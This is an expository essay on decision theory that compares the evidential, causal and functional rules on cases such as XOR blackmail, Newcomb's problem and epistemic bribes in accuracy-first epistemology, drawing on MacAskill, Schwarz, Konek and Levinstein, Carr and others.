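The two prisoners who think alike face these sentences, in years:

| | Partner confesses | Partner stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Confess | −5 | 0 |
| Stay silent | −8 | −1 |

Confessing dominates, but with an 80% match the evidential rule favors silence, by −2.4 to −4.

She cannot apply the procedure rule until she knows why their choices match. If he is a perfect psychological twin, they share one output, so silence scores −1 and confessing −5. But an 80% match could also come from a shared upbringing that makes two different procedures tend towards the same act. In that case, supposing that her procedure had a different output would not change his choice, so she should confess.

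Most real partners would fall in between. Let r be her credence that he runs her procedure, and suppose that if he doesn't, he is as likely to confess as not, whatever she supposes about D. Silence then scores 6r − 2 higher than confessing, so she should stay silent if r is above one third. If r is 0.6, that alone produces the 80% match, since 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, and the scores are the same as under the evidential rule. If r is 0.2 and their upbringing accounts for the rest of the match, silence scores −3.8 and confessing −3. She can therefore apply the evidential rule knowing only the 80% figure, but to apply the procedure rule she also needs r.

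Neal thinks she should confess. He compares the dilemma to his impersonal version of Newcomb's problem, where an agent's choice is evidence about what people like her do but does not influence them.

### A letter about termites

Soares and Benja Fallenstein devised a case called XOR blackmail, in which the procedure rule and the evidential rule recommend different responses. A homeowner has heard a rumor that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether it does and predicts how she would respond to a letter asking for $1,000. He sends the letter if and only if either the house has termites or she will pay, but not both. (XOR means "exclusive or".) She has just received the letter, which explains all this.

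If she pays, she can infer that she has no termites, so paying has an evidential score of −1,000. If she refuses, she can infer that she does, so refusing scores −1,000,000. The evidential rule favors paying, even though paying doesn't affect whether she has termites. The causal rule favors refusing. If p is her credence in termites after receiving the letter, paying scores −1,000,000p − 1,000 and refusing scores −1,000,000p.

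The procedure rule also favors refusing, but for another reason. Suppose that before the letter came, her credence in termites was 0.01. If her procedure returns "pay", she gets a letter only when the house is sound, and then she loses $1,000. If it returns "refuse", she gets a letter only when she has termites, and she keeps her money. The scores are

- paying: 0.01 × (−1,000,000) + 0.99 × (−1,000) = −10,990
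- refusing: 0.01 × (−1,000,000) + 0.99 × 0 = −10,000

Her output affects when she gets letters but not whether she has termites.

Yudkowsky and Soares prefer this case to the smoking one because the tickle defense doesn't help. The letter still links paying with a sound house, however well the homeowner knows her own mind. An evidential decision theorist could avoid paying by settling on a policy before any letter arrived. At that point her policy would be no evidence about termites, and its evidential score would be −10,990 for paying or −10,000 for refusing. The evidential and procedure rules therefore disagree partly about whether she should take the letter into account before she scores her acts.

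### Supposing that a computation came out differently

A fixed function with fixed inputs has only one possible output. To evaluate any act other than the one her procedure returns, the agent therefore has to suppose a mathematical falsehood, like 6288 + 1048 = 7337. Yudkowsky and Soares say the main drawback of their theory, compared with causal decision theory, is that it lacks a satisfactory account of such suppositions. They point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false. But mathematicians don't know whether the conjecture is true, whereas a functional decision theorist may be nearly certain that her procedure returns "one box" and still have to ask what would follow if it didn't.

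Schwarz notes in *On Functional Decision Theory* that mathematicians suppose falsehoods when they prove something by contradiction. In such a proof, anything that follows from the supposition holds under it, and everything follows from a mathematical falsehood. An agent who reasoned this way would conclude that if D were "both boxes", the opaque box would be empty and also contain a million. Schwarz also doubts that her credences under the supposition would obey the axioms of probability. She would be certain that D is "both boxes", but presumably also remain certain of basic arithmetic, which implies that D is "one box". This doubt undermines Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that Joyce's representation theorem covers their rule.

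Abram Demski, who defends theories of this kind, replies that there are now ways to assign probabilities to mathematical claims without assuming that the agent knows everything those claims imply. He admits that these methods have so far produced something closer to the evidential rule's conditional probabilities.

Yudkowsky and Soares set the problem aside by giving the agent a graph with a node for D. In Newcomb's problem, arrows run from this node to the agent's act and to the prediction. In the smoking case, no arrow runs from it to cancer. Given this graph, setting D is no harder than an ordinary intervention.

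Drawing the graph can also show that a case is missing details. Mary, who is deciding whether to shoot Alfred, may have a lesion that makes people shoot and miss. No arrow can run from the lesion to D, because a lesion can't change what a function returns for given inputs. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Soares and the philosopher Benjamin Levinstein therefore assume that some people shoot or refrain automatically, whatever the procedure returns, and that the lesion makes automatic shooting more common. They also assume that a fifth of people have the lesion, and that the procedure is equally likely to be in control with or without it. When the procedure is in control, shooting has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−30) = 2, so the procedure should return "shoot". That answer conflicts with Egan's intuition about Mary, though Soares and Levinstein say that filling in the details differently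 may give a different answer.

The modeler still has to decide where the graph's arrows go. Pearl explained how to infer a causal graph from observation and experiment, but Yudkowsky and Soares know of no comparable method for dependence on a procedure. The graph turns a judgment about what depends on D into a score, but that judgment is the main thing in dispute. Demski answers that causal decision theorists also take their graphs as given. He suspects that a robot playing repeatedly against an exact copy of itself would find it easier to learn that it controls the copy than to learn that the two run on separate computers. He may be right, but a person who meets Newcomb's predictor only once has no repeated trials to learn from.

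### When two systems run the same procedure

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), William MacAskill doubts that there is always a fact about which procedure a system runs. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly where an ordinary one doesn't. It computes the negative of each answer if the sign means what it means here, but the same function as ours if people there use the sign to mark positive numbers. MacAskill thinks there are just two physical processes and a choice about how to interpret them. If so, it may be indeterminate whether a predictor ran the agent's procedure, and therefore how many boxes she should take.

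One reader of his post replied that the agent can translate. If her simulation outputs "une boîte" when she outputs "one box", the two outputs correspond because of what the predictor does with them. This seems a good answer for predictors, who have to interpret their models to act on them. But MacAskill also worries that too many translations are possible. Under some strange translation, part of the American economy might match the steps of her procedure, and supposing a different output would then also change the economy. Demski agrees that a successful account must avoid this, but he thinks that anyone who believes minds are computations needs such an account anyway.

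Many predictors don't run anything like the agent's procedure. If Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, a predictor can do better than chance by asking where people come from. Neal's predictor, who sorts people into categories, works in much the same way. The procedure rule then seems to recommend taking both boxes, and some of its defenders accept this. MacAskill objects that the appeal of taking one box never seemed to depend on how the predictor worked. Demski suggests that the choices the predictor generalizes from may depend partly on the output of the agent's procedure. If a fairy tale that a tenth of Scots read as children is part of why a Scottish agent takes both boxes, then if her procedure had a different output, that tenth might choose differently too, though perhaps not enough to change the prediction.

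The distinction also leads to sudden changes of advice. Suppose a gene inclines people to take one box and also, by a blind process, fills the box. The agent should then take both. If someone instead looks at the gene, predicts her choice and fills the box accordingly, a functional decision theorist will presumably want her to take only one. MacAskill imagines a series of small steps between the two cases and finds it implausible that one tiny physical change should reverse the advice.

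Defenders of the rule reply that any rule has such reversals. For example, a traveler should switch hotels once hers raises its price enough. But the two hotels are about equally good at that point, whereas one-boxing's score drops by hundreds of thousands of dollars when an arrow disappears from the graph. If the agent is merely unsure whether a 99% reliable prediction depends on D, her scores change gradually with her credence that it does, and one-boxing wins if that credence is above about 0.001. This gradual change doesn't help if she knows all the physical facts and the only open question is what counts as running her procedure.

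### Choosing a known loss

A blackmailer has written a program that will publish a secret, costing his victim $1,000,000, unless she sends him $1,000. He can't stop the program once it is running, so he starts it only if he predicts that she will pay. Once it is running, the evidential and causal rules both favor paying. Under the procedure rule, she will be blackmailed and lose $1,000 if her procedure is to pay, but if it is to refuse, she will be blackmailed only if he makes a mistake. If he wrongly expects payment from 0.09% of those who would refuse, refusing costs $900 on average. She should therefore refuse, even after she has received the demand and knows that he misjudged her.

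Schwarz finds such advice insane. He writes that "not being blackmailed isn't on the table" for the victim. In his version, one payment of $1 would save her from ruin, and she will never be in a similar situation again.

In MacAskill's harsher example, an agent must take one of two open boxes. The left one contains a bomb that will burn her to death, and the right one is empty but costs $100. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion times simulated her long ago and would have left the bomb out if he had predicted that she would take the left box. His note says that he predicted the right one. She is the last person in the universe, so her choice can't affect anyone else. A procedure that returns "left" saves $100 in all but one case in a trillion trillion. If burning to death is no worse than losing a hundred trillion trillion dollars, that procedure has the higher score, and the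 rule favors taking the left box even though she can see the bomb.

MacAskill says this violates a basic principle he calls *Guaranteed Payoffs*, which says that an agent who is certain what each act would yield should choose the one that yields the most. Demski replies that MacAskill is like someone who calls a favorable bet irrational after seeing it lose. Under the probabilities that define the problem, "left" is almost certain to do better. But unlike a gambler who has already lost, the agent in front of the bomb can still take the other box.

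Others replied that the principle gives bad advice to Derek Parfit's hitchhiker. A driver who is good at detecting lies will rescue him from the desert only if he is going to pay her $1,000 in the city. Once he is there, paying gets him nothing, but if he is the kind of person who wouldn't pay, she will probably leave him to die. Many people think he should pay, but they may be thinking of his debt to someone who saved his life. If he cares about keeping his word, paying can be best under the causal rule too. Schwarz similarly argues that a blackmail victim has good reason to refuse if she would rather see her blackmailer ruined along with her than give in. MacAskill adds that one can rate acts and characters separately. It might be best to be the kind of person who takes the left box, even though taking it would be a terrible mistake.

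Schwarz also describes a case where following the procedure rule seems to bring no compensating advantage. A woman is deciding whether to have a child, which would make her miserable, and she has reason to think that her father faced the same choice and used the same procedure. Suppose her life is worth 100 to her without a child and 40 with one, and never having existed would be worth 0. If she thinks there is a 70% chance that she would never have existed had the procedure returned "no child", then having no child scores 30 and having one scores 40. Under the rule, she should have the child and be miserable, although she already exists. One reader objected that if the match between the generations were perfect, the story would need an endless line of ancestors who all made the same choice. Schwarz replies that he meant an imperfect match, which seems enough to answer the objection.

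Some readers questioned the bomb case by asking what the simulated agent saw when the predictor ran its simulation. If the simulated agent also saw a bomb, an agent who sees one can't be sure that she isn't in the simulation.

### An agent who may be the prediction

Neal uses this kind of uncertainty to argue that the causal rule itself sometimes favors taking one box. He thinks a predictor could reach an accuracy such as 99.99% only by simulating each person's thoughts in detail. Someone's choice might depend on whether a particular memory comes back to her, or on whether her pencil breaks during a calculation, and no set of categories would capture that. Neal assumes a functionalist view of the mind, on which a detailed enough simulation would be conscious. Its thoughts would be indistinguishable from the person's, so an agent thinking about the boxes can't tell whether she is the person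 or the simulation.

If she is the person, taking one box instead of two costs her $1,000. If she is the simulation, her choice of one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real box, because he waits for the simulation's choice before he fills it. Neal gives each possibility a probability of one half, so

U(one box) − U(both boxes) = 0.5 × (−1,000) + 0.5 × 1,000,000 = 499,500

Taking one box has the higher expected payoff as long as her credence that she is the simulation is above about 0.001, so the probabilities don't need to be equal. The argument doesn't require anything to influence the past or anyone to suppose a mathematical falsehood.

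The argument requires her to care what the real person gets. If she cared only about herself, she should choose as if she were the real person, since the simulation will soon end whatever she does. The causal rule would then again favor taking both boxes. Neal finds such indifference bizarre in someone who has almost the same thoughts as the real person and may be that person. He also accepts that people who think a simulation would feel nothing can be sure they aren't one. In that case, he would treat the prediction like one made by category and take both boxes.

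Neal doesn't think the simulation and the person must always choose alike. Suppose the predictor runs three simulations and goes by the majority, and each of them, like the person, takes one box with a probability of about 99.983%. The person then gets eight cents more on average than if all of them always took one box. This is a reason not to treat the person and her simulations as a single chooser whose acts must match. It is less of a problem for the procedure rule, because a procedure can return a probability instead of an act. The procedure score is then the average payoff that Neal maximizes.

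Yudkowsky and Soares could question whether accurate prediction needs a simulation at all. If a predictor knows that someone follows the causal rule, he can deduce in a few steps that she will take both boxes, without reproducing her experience. Neal would reply that in a proper Newcomb problem some people take one box and others take both, and that many of them don't follow any rule that strictly. His argument therefore covers a predictor who has to foresee the choices of ordinary people almost perfectly. If the predictor only has to know which theory a committed decision theorist accepts, the theorist has no reason to think she might be a simulation, and the causal and procedure rules still disagree about what she should do.

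## When a belief influences the fact it is scored against

Some philosophers also apply decision theories to beliefs, scoring them by closeness to the truth instead of utility. In *accuracy-first epistemology*, a credence is good in itself only if it is accurate. Supporters try to justify the rules of rational belief, such as the axioms of probability, as ways of becoming accurate.

The *Brier score*, a common measure, penalizes a credence by the square of its distance from the truth. A credence of c in a proposition receives a penalty of (1 − c)² if the proposition is true and c² if it is false. For example, a credence of 0.8 in rain receives a penalty of 0.04 if it rains and 0.64 if it doesn't. An agent with several credences adds up or averages their penalties.

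If the proposition has a chance p of being true, the expected penalty is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = p(1 − p) + (c − p)²

The first term on the right is the same for every credence, and the second is zero only when c = p. An agent who wants to be accurate should therefore match her credence to the chance. But this calculation uses the same p for every c, just as Savage's basic score uses one weight for each column. That is usually harmless, since believing that it will rain, for example, does not affect the weather.

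### Credences that change the chances

In 2013, the philosopher Hilary Greaves published a set of cases in which a credence does affect what it is about. Konek and Levinstein (2017), in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, discuss three of them. In one, Bob is about to leap over a chasm, and confidence helps him so much that his chance of success equals his credence that he will succeed. His expected penalty is

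c(1 − c)² + (1 − c)c² = c(1 − c)

This is 0.25 if his credence is 0.5. It is zero if his credence is 0 or 1, because if Bob is certain about whether he will make it, he will be right.

In another case, Alice is hoping for a promotion from an insecure boss who prefers people without much confidence. If her credence that she will get it is c, her chance is 1 − c. Her expected penalty is

(1 − c)(1 − c)² + c × c² = 1 − 3c + 3c²

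Her expected penalty is lowest, at 0.25, when c is 0.5, the only credence that matches the chance it produces. If she were 90% confident, her chance would be 0.1 and her expected penalty would be 0.73.

The evidential and causal rules both use these formulas, because here a credence is a cause of the chance as well as evidence about it. A third rule holds fixed the chance that results from the agent's present credence and selects the credence that would fit that chance best. If Bob's credence is 0.7, his chance is also 0.7, so he should stay at 0.7. If Alice's credence is 0.7, her chance is 0.3, so a credence of 0.3 would fit better. But if she moved to 0.3, her chance would become 0.7.

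| | Bob's leap | Alice's promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Evidential rule | 0 or 1 | 0.5 |
| Causal rule | 0 or 1 | 0.5 |
| Truth held fixed | Any credence, once he has it | Only 0.5 is stable |

The evidential and causal rules favor different credences when a credence indicates the truth without affecting it. Suppose that yesterday a perfect forecaster foresaw Bob's credence that a sealed box contains a prize, and used a lottery to place a prize there with a chance equal to that credence. If Bob becomes certain that the prize is there, then it is, so the evidential rule still favors 0 or 1. But his credence cannot change what is in the box, so the causal rule holds the contents fixed and favors whatever credence he already has.

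### The bribe

In Greaves's most troubling case, Emily is walking in a garden and plainly sees a child playing in front of her. Ten other children are in a summerhouse. They can read her mind, and if her credence that there is a child in front of her is x, the chance that each of them will come out is 1 − x/2. If she is certain that the child is there, each of the ten has an even chance of coming out, and she can do no better than a credence of 0.5 for each. If she convinces herself that no child is there, all ten will certainly come out, and she can be certain that they will.

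If her credences about the ten children match the chances, her expected total penalty is

(1 − x)² + 10 × (x/2)(1 − x/2) = 1 + 3x − 1.5x²

The penalty rises from 1 when x is 0 to 2.5 when x is 1. By believing something obviously false, Emily makes one credence as inaccurate as possible and ten others perfectly accurate. Greaves calls this an epistemic bribe, and under both the evidential and causal rules, Emily should take it. With n children in the summerhouse, the penalty is 1 if she takes the bribe and n/4 if she refuses, so taking it lowers her penalty whenever there are more than four children. Under some other measures of accuracy, taking this bribe would not improve her score, but Konek and Levinstein point out that for any measure one can design a bribe that would.

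The rule that holds the truth fixed rejects the bribe. Suppose Emily believes what she sees. Each of the other children then has a one-half chance of coming out, and her expected penalty is 2.5. Under this rule she assesses the bribed credences by the same chances, so their expected penalty is 1 for the visible child plus 0.5 for each of the others, or 6 in total.

Suppose instead that she has taken the bribe. All ten children come out, and her penalty is 1. With the truth held fixed, being certain of all eleven children would reduce her penalty to zero. But if she adopted those credences, the chance of each of the ten coming out would drop to one half, and her expected penalty would be 5.

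### Fitting the world

Konek and Levinstein argue that Emily should be judged by the fixed truth, because having a belief is different from the act of adopting it. They use the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If butter is on his list and he buys margarine, he has made a mistake that he can't correct by changing the list. If the detective writes "butter" when he has bought margarine, the mistake is in her record. An act is good if it makes the world fit what the agent wants, but a belief is good if it fits the world. Even if God's belief that there is light caused the light, the belief would be good because it was true, not because of what it caused.

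Konek and Levinstein turn this distinction into a formula. An agent rates each option by its value at every possible world, averaged by her present credences P(w). The value of an act A at a world is

[P_A(w)/P(w)] × v(w)

where P_A(w) is the world's probability after imaging on A and v(w) is its utility. The ratio measures how much the act promotes that world. Multiplying by P(w) and adding up gives Σ P_A(w)v(w), the causal score. The value of a set of credences at a world is just minus its penalty there. There is no ratio to cancel P(w), so the weights stay fixed. The same theory of preference therefore gives the causal score for acts and a version of Savage's score for beliefs.

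Greaves objected that a Savage-style score depends on how one divides the states. Konek and Levinstein answer that the accuracy of all the agent's credences together is what matters, so the right states are those detailed enough to settle every proposition she has a credence in.

On their view, taking the bribe is the best act for someone who cares only about accuracy, but the belief it leaves her with is irrational. They compare her to someone who has strong evidence that her partner is cheating but would be better off believing that he isn't. Building the Large Hadron Collider can also make people's beliefs more accurate, but nobody thinks that failing to build one in itself makes a person's beliefs irrational.

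Their rule needs an extra principle to condemn Emily after she has taken the bribe. By then she is certain that there is no child in front of her, so by her own credences her expected penalty is zero. Konek and Levinstein therefore say that if her evidence establishes what the chances are, she should use those chances to estimate accuracy, even if her credences differ. They give an accuracy-based argument for this principle but admit that it isn't fully general, because it gives the wrong answer if the bribe rewards her for having inaccurate credences about the chances themselves.

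They must also accept that a rational person sometimes passes up accuracy she knows she could have. They reply with an example about gifts. Someone could make sure his partner likes her birthday present by buying her socks and giving her a pill that makes her want socks. Paying attention to what she already wants may succeed less often, but it is the right way to match a gift to her desires. Similarly, they think the rules of rational belief are a good means of being accurate in the right way.

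Marxen, in *Epistemic Utility Theory's Difficult Future*, compares Emily to a car trader choosing between a new car and a used one that now have the same market value. The new car will lose value as soon as he buys it. A car is valuable because of its market price, whatever caused that price, but the trader should still consider how buying the car will change that price. So even if a belief's value doesn't come from its effects, it doesn't follow that someone pursuing accurate beliefs should ignore those effects. Konek and Levinstein can answer that buying a car is an act, and they agree that acts should be judged by their effects. But this answer makes it harder for them to say that the rules of belief are a means to accuracy, because choosing a means is also an act.

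Their rule can also leave an agent with no rational credence at all. Suppose Alice is certain to get the promotion if her credence is below 0.5 and certain not to get it otherwise. If her credence is below 0.5, she should prefer a credence of 1, and if it is 0.5 or above, she should prefer 0. She is like the man in Damascus, who had no ratifiable act. The causal rule still gives an answer of 0.5, with a penalty of 0.25. Konek and Levinstein accept the dilemma and say that practical rationality has such dilemmas too. In their example, Betsy can press either of two buttons, and whichever she prefers will pay her $50 while the other will pay $100.

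### Accuracy without the probability axioms

Joyce gave the best-known accuracy argument for the probability axioms in 1998. He proved that, under a range of accuracy measures, if a person's credences violate the axioms, some other set of credences is more accurate however the world turns out. Michael Caie argued in 2013 that this result is not always a reason to obey the axioms.

Carr, in *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief*, gives a version of Caie's argument set in a yoga class. A student learns from a perfectly reliable teacher that she will manage a handstand if and only if her credence that she will is 0.5 or less. Consider three pairs of credences, in success and in failure:

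| Credences | Penalty if she succeeds | Penalty if she fails | What would happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0 | 0.25 | 1.25 | She succeeds |
| 0.75 and 0.25 | 0.125 | 1.125 | She fails |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | She succeeds |

The first pair violates the axioms because the credences don't add up to 1. The second pair obeys them and is more accurate in both columns. Joyce's theorem implies that such a pair exists. But if she adopted the second pair, she would fail, and her penalty would be 1.125 instead of 0.25. From Caie's point of view, anyone who recommends the second pair because it is more accurate in both columns is making the same mistake as the student who reasoned that she shouldn't study. The third pair is the best that obeys the axioms, and its penalty is still twice that of the first. The evidential and causal rules both favor the first pair.

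Joyce replied in a 2013 talk by distinguishing whether a choice is rational from whether its result is. Suppose that, before Newcomb's predictor makes his forecast, someone is offered a pill that would make her take one box. A causal decision theorist will tell her to swallow it, but will still call her irrational when she takes one box. Similarly, the yoga student might do well to adopt credences that are irrational to have.

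Carr grants that this is somewhat plausible here but thinks it fails in a case like Bob's, where a student's chance of managing a handstand equals her credence that she will. Suppose that before the teacher told her this, her credence in success, conditional on its being true, was 0.5. By *conditionalization*, the rule that one's new credences should equal one's old conditional credences, her credence should now be 0.5. Under the evidential and causal rules, she should instead become certain one way or the other. There is nothing wrong with being certain of success and then succeeding, so Joyce could criticize only how she became certain, but he would be recommending exactly that change.

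Carr argues that it can be reasonable for this student to be uncertain. Brain scans might give her good evidence that she is the kind of person who stays unsure in such situations. What the teacher told her also gives her no more reason to expect success than failure. And it would be strange if the same evidence supported certainty of success and certainty of failure, but nothing in between.

Konek and Levinstein permit the student any credence, so they don't have to rule out 0.5. But their rule applies only to the credences she has at a given time. If she jumped from 0.5 to 1 for no reason, they would need a separate rule about changing one's mind to explain what she did wrong.

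### What the fixed-truth score measures

Carr agrees that rational belief should follow the fixed-truth rule, but doesn't think anyone has explained why. The student knows that if she became certain of success, her credence would be perfectly accurate. But while her credence is 0.5, the fixed-truth rule gives certainty an expected penalty of 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. When a person knows what a quantity will be, her expected value for it should be that number, which here is 0. Carr concludes that the 0.5 can't be the expected penalty for her being certain. The average includes worlds where certainty of success would be wrong, but she isn't certain of success in any of them.

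Konek and Levinstein could say that the score measures how well a set of credences describes the world as it is, whether or not anybody has those credences. In the same way, one can judge the accuracy of an old map without asking who is using it. This gives the score a meaning, but doesn't explain why a person should care about it more than about how accurate she will actually be. According to Carr, keeping the probability axioms and conditionalization means giving up the idea that was supposed to justify them, which is that rational belief aims at accuracy.

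Carr also points out that the fixed-truth score can favor being wrong about one's own mind. For example, it could allow someone to be certain of a proposition and also certain that she doesn't believe it. The evidential and causal rules never allow this, because getting one's own credences right improves accuracy without any loss elsewhere. Konek and Levinstein avoid the problem by assuming that agents always know their own credences. Making this a requirement of rationality raises another problem, since introspection is fallible and people can have evidence that they are wrong about what they believe.

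Scoring credences by their distance from the chance instead of the truth would make every credence equally good in Bob's case. But suppose a credence of 0.79 would make the chance 0.79, while any other credence would make the chance differ from it by 0.5. Then 0.79 scores best, and Carr objects that this is no reason to think the evidence supports it. Konek and Levinstein's rule also favors 0.79, because every other credence would give the agent a reason to prefer a different one. They can reply that once she knows she has a credence of 0.79, her evidence does support that credence, as Alice's evidence supports 0.5.

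### Taking the bribe

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew accepts that Emily should take the bribe. Marxen explains that Pettigrew attributes our contrary intuition to a rule of thumb: we check whether a belief fits the evidence because this is much easier than calculating expected accuracy. The rule nearly always gives the right answer, and Pettigrew thinks it fails only in bizarre cases where a belief influences its own accuracy.

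Marxen argues that such cases are common. In one example, Sony has to take a mathematics course that will go badly unless he does some unpleasant preparation. Whenever he is very confident that something will go badly, he can't bring himself to prepare for it. His record suggests an even chance that he will avoid this pessimism, so a credence of 0.5 that the course will go badly seems right. That credence has a penalty of 0.25. But if he became certain that the course would go badly, he almost certainly wouldn't prepare, and his expected penalty would be close to zero. Under the causal rule, a credence of 0.5 is therefore irrational. Our intuition about Sony is much harder to dismiss than our intuition about mind-reading children, because people often have to judge how they will do at something that their confidence affects.

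In *A Problem for Credal Consequentialism*, Caie doesn't think bribes, or violations of the probability axioms and conditionalization, decisively refute the causal rule for beliefs. He compares the rule to consequentialism in ethics, the view that the right act is the one with the best results. If a simple theory gives sensible answers in most central cases, its strange answers elsewhere may be discoveries instead of counterexamples. His own objection is that the rule fails in many more cases than people had noticed. To score a set of credences, an agent must be able to consider the different ways its accuracy might depend on her adopting it, and she often lacks the concepts to do so. Its expected accuracy is then undefined, and Caie argues that the causal rule must either permit every set of credences, forbid every one, or give no verdict.

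## Tests for choosing between the rules

A causal or evidential decision theorist can always accept a strange verdict as a discovery, as Caie suggests, so exchanging example cases may never settle the dispute. Some philosophers have therefore looked for general standards, such as whether a rule makes its followers rich or lets them benefit from free information. Such a standard helps only if someone can accept it before deciding whether an act should change the weights of states it doesn't influence.

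### Who ends up richer

If money is all people want, and those who follow one rule regularly end up richer than those who follow another, then the first rule seems better. Suppose 100 people take one of Newcomb's boxes and 100 take both, and the predictor is right about 95 in each group:

| | Million in the box | Box empty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxers | 95 people get $1,000,000 | 5 people get nothing | $95,000,000 |
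| Two-boxers | 5 people get $1,001,000 | 95 people get $1,000 | $5,100,000 |

Lewis replied in 1981 that two-boxers are poorer because the predictor offered them less. Most one-boxers had a choice between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, and most two-boxers had a choice between nothing and $1,000. Among people with the same options, two-boxers got $1,000 more. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* compares one-boxers to people who fly business class, who are richer than other passengers but didn't get rich by buying the ticket.

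An evidential decision theorist answers that the agent can choose which group to join, because people who take one box to become rich almost always succeed, unlike people who buy an expensive ticket to become rich. A causal decision theorist says that the agent can choose only how many boxes to take, since the predictor has already settled which options she has.

The test's result also depends on which homeowners it includes. Among those who have received the letter about termites, those who pay lose $1,000 each and those who refuse lose $1,000,000. But among all homeowners, those who would refuse lose slightly less on average than those who would pay. The evidential rule therefore does better among homeowners who received the letter, and the causal and procedure rules do better among all homeowners.

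An evidential decision theorist can say that the homeowner should compare herself only with people who share her evidence, all of whom have the letter. But V(A) is an estimate of the average wealth of people who share her evidence and do A, so restricting the test in this way assumes that the evidential score is the right one.

### Becoming a one-boxer

Schwarz calls it uncontroversial that an agent who learns about the boxes before the predictor does his work should commit herself to taking one box if she can. By committing he means turning her future self into an automaton that will carry out the plan. At this stage her commitment would influence the prediction, so a causal decision theorist should be willing to pay up to 950,000 − 51,000 = $899,000 for it.

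A causal decision theorist can accept that one-boxers' wealth makes the disposition to take one box worth acquiring, and still hold that taking one box is irrational. Joyce took the same view of a pill that makes people take one box. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that someone who takes both boxes may have prepared badly for the problem, but her choice is still rational given her current situation.

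*Functional Decision Theory* objects that the correct theory should recommend its own use. A causal decision theorist who expects to meet the predictor wants to stop following her theory as soon as possible. She might also hide decision theory textbooks from people she loves, because becoming convinced of the theory she considers correct could lose them a million dollars. Joyce and the philosopher Simon Burgess accept that a rational agent's plans can conflict with her later choices in this way.

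The causal rule can consistently recommend committing to one box before the prediction and taking both boxes afterwards, because only the earlier commitment can cause the million to be there. It is also easy to invent cases where a theory's followers do badly. If a billionaire gave a million dollars to everyone who rejected functional decision theory, its supporters would have a reason to abandon it, but not a reason to think it false. They can answer that Newcomb's predictor, unlike the billionaire, responds only to what people choose, not why. That difference is real, but a causal decision theorist can still say that the predictor pays people for what he expected them to do, and that they can no longer affect his expectation when they choose.

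### Advice from someone who can see

The friend who has seen inside the opaque box will signal that taking both boxes is better, whatever she saw. The principle behind this argument needs care, because rational people sometimes do things that no fully informed adviser would recommend. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrates this with the Miners Problem, in which rescuers can block either of two shafts against a flood but don't know which shaft the miners are in. In the usual version, blocking the right shaft saves all ten miners, blocking the wrong one saves none, and blocking neither saves nine. If the rescuers think the shafts equally likely, they should block neither, though anyone who knew where the miners were would tell them to block that shaft.

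The principle must therefore be that an agent should do what a fully informed friend would recommend if she *knows* what that is. The agent in Newcomb's problem knows, but the rescuers don't. Neither does the man running from Death, because the advice would depend on which city is in the appointment book.

Suppose the student with the exam has a friend who can foresee only whether the student will pass. The friend may reason that an evening out would make either result more pleasant, and so give the student the bad advice to go out. A better friend would ask whether the student would pass if she studied and whether she would pass if she didn't.

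So the friend has to hold fixed only the facts that the agent can't influence. A causal decision theorist can give a good reason for this restriction, but an evidential decision theorist hasn't accepted it. The argument is still uncomfortable for her, because once she had seen into the box, she too would take both boxes, whatever she saw. She must therefore say that it can be rational to reject an act she knows she would choose if she were better informed.

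### An act's actual value

The friend can be seen as reporting each act's *actual value*, or how much good it would in fact do. Someone without such a friend has to estimate it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Andrew Bacon proved in 2022 that only causal decision theory maximizes the expectation of actual value. He thinks this expectation should be the basic guide to action.

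One can see why the evidential rule fails here by starting from three premises:

1. In each possible world w, every act A open to the agent has an actual value a(A, w), which doesn't depend on anyone's credences.
2. If she does A in w, then a(A, w) is the utility of w.
3. She should choose the act for which the average of a(A, w), weighted by her credences P(w), is highest.

The score is then

score(A) = Σ P(w)a(A, w)

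Such an average has to change in proportion to the credences. Suppose Ann is certain that the million is in the box and thinks she is as likely to take one box as both. Her evidential score for one box is 1,000,000. Ben is certain that the box is empty and thinks there is a 10% chance that he will take one box. His score for one box is 0. If Cath's credences are exactly halfway between theirs, her expectation of any quantity that the facts alone settle must be halfway too, at 500,000. But her credence is 0.25 that she takes one box and it is full, and 0.05 that she takes one box and it is empty. Her evidential score for one box is therefore

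0.25/0.30 × 1,000,000 ≈ 833,000

No choice of actual values could produce this, because the evidential score divides by the probability of the act. The causal score is 500,000.

The three premises rule out Jeffrey's score, but they don't by themselves imply that the agent should take both boxes. They leave open what one-boxing is worth in a world where the agent takes both and the opaque box is empty. A causal decision theorist will say it is worth nothing, because the agent would have found the box empty. Someone who prefers backtracking counterfactuals will say it is worth a million, because the predictor would have foreseen the agent taking one box. With that value, the average favors taking one box if the predictor is always right. The argument for taking both boxes therefore needs a fourth premise, that an act's actual value depends only on what the act would influence.

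An evidential decision theorist can also reject the first premise. Saying what an untaken act would have yielded requires facts such as how an untossed coin would have landed, and her rule doesn't use them. Anyone who believes that acts have actual values in the causal sense will find it very natural to maximize the expectation of those values, and has a good reason in Bacon's result to reject the evidential rule, but the result will not persuade someone who doubts that such values exist.

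### Free information

It seems obvious that an agent can't expect to do worse by learning something relevant for free before she chooses. The statistician I. J. Good published a short proof of this in 1967. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, reports that Savage had already proved a form of it and that Ramsey had sketched a version in two unpublished pages in the 1920s.

Suppose an experiment has several possible results. Let g(k, j) be the probability of result k multiplied by the score that act j would have after the agent saw that result. If she chooses now, she has to pick one act for every result, and the best she can do is

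max over j of [Σ over k of g(k, j)]

If she waits, she can pick the best act for each result, which gives her

Σ over k of [max over j of g(k, j)]

The second number can't be lower, because each of its terms is at least as high as the corresponding term in the first. For example, the agent with the umbrella scores −0.7 by taking it and −3 by leaving it. With a perfect forecast, she would take it only in the rain and score 0, so the forecast is worth 0.7 to her.

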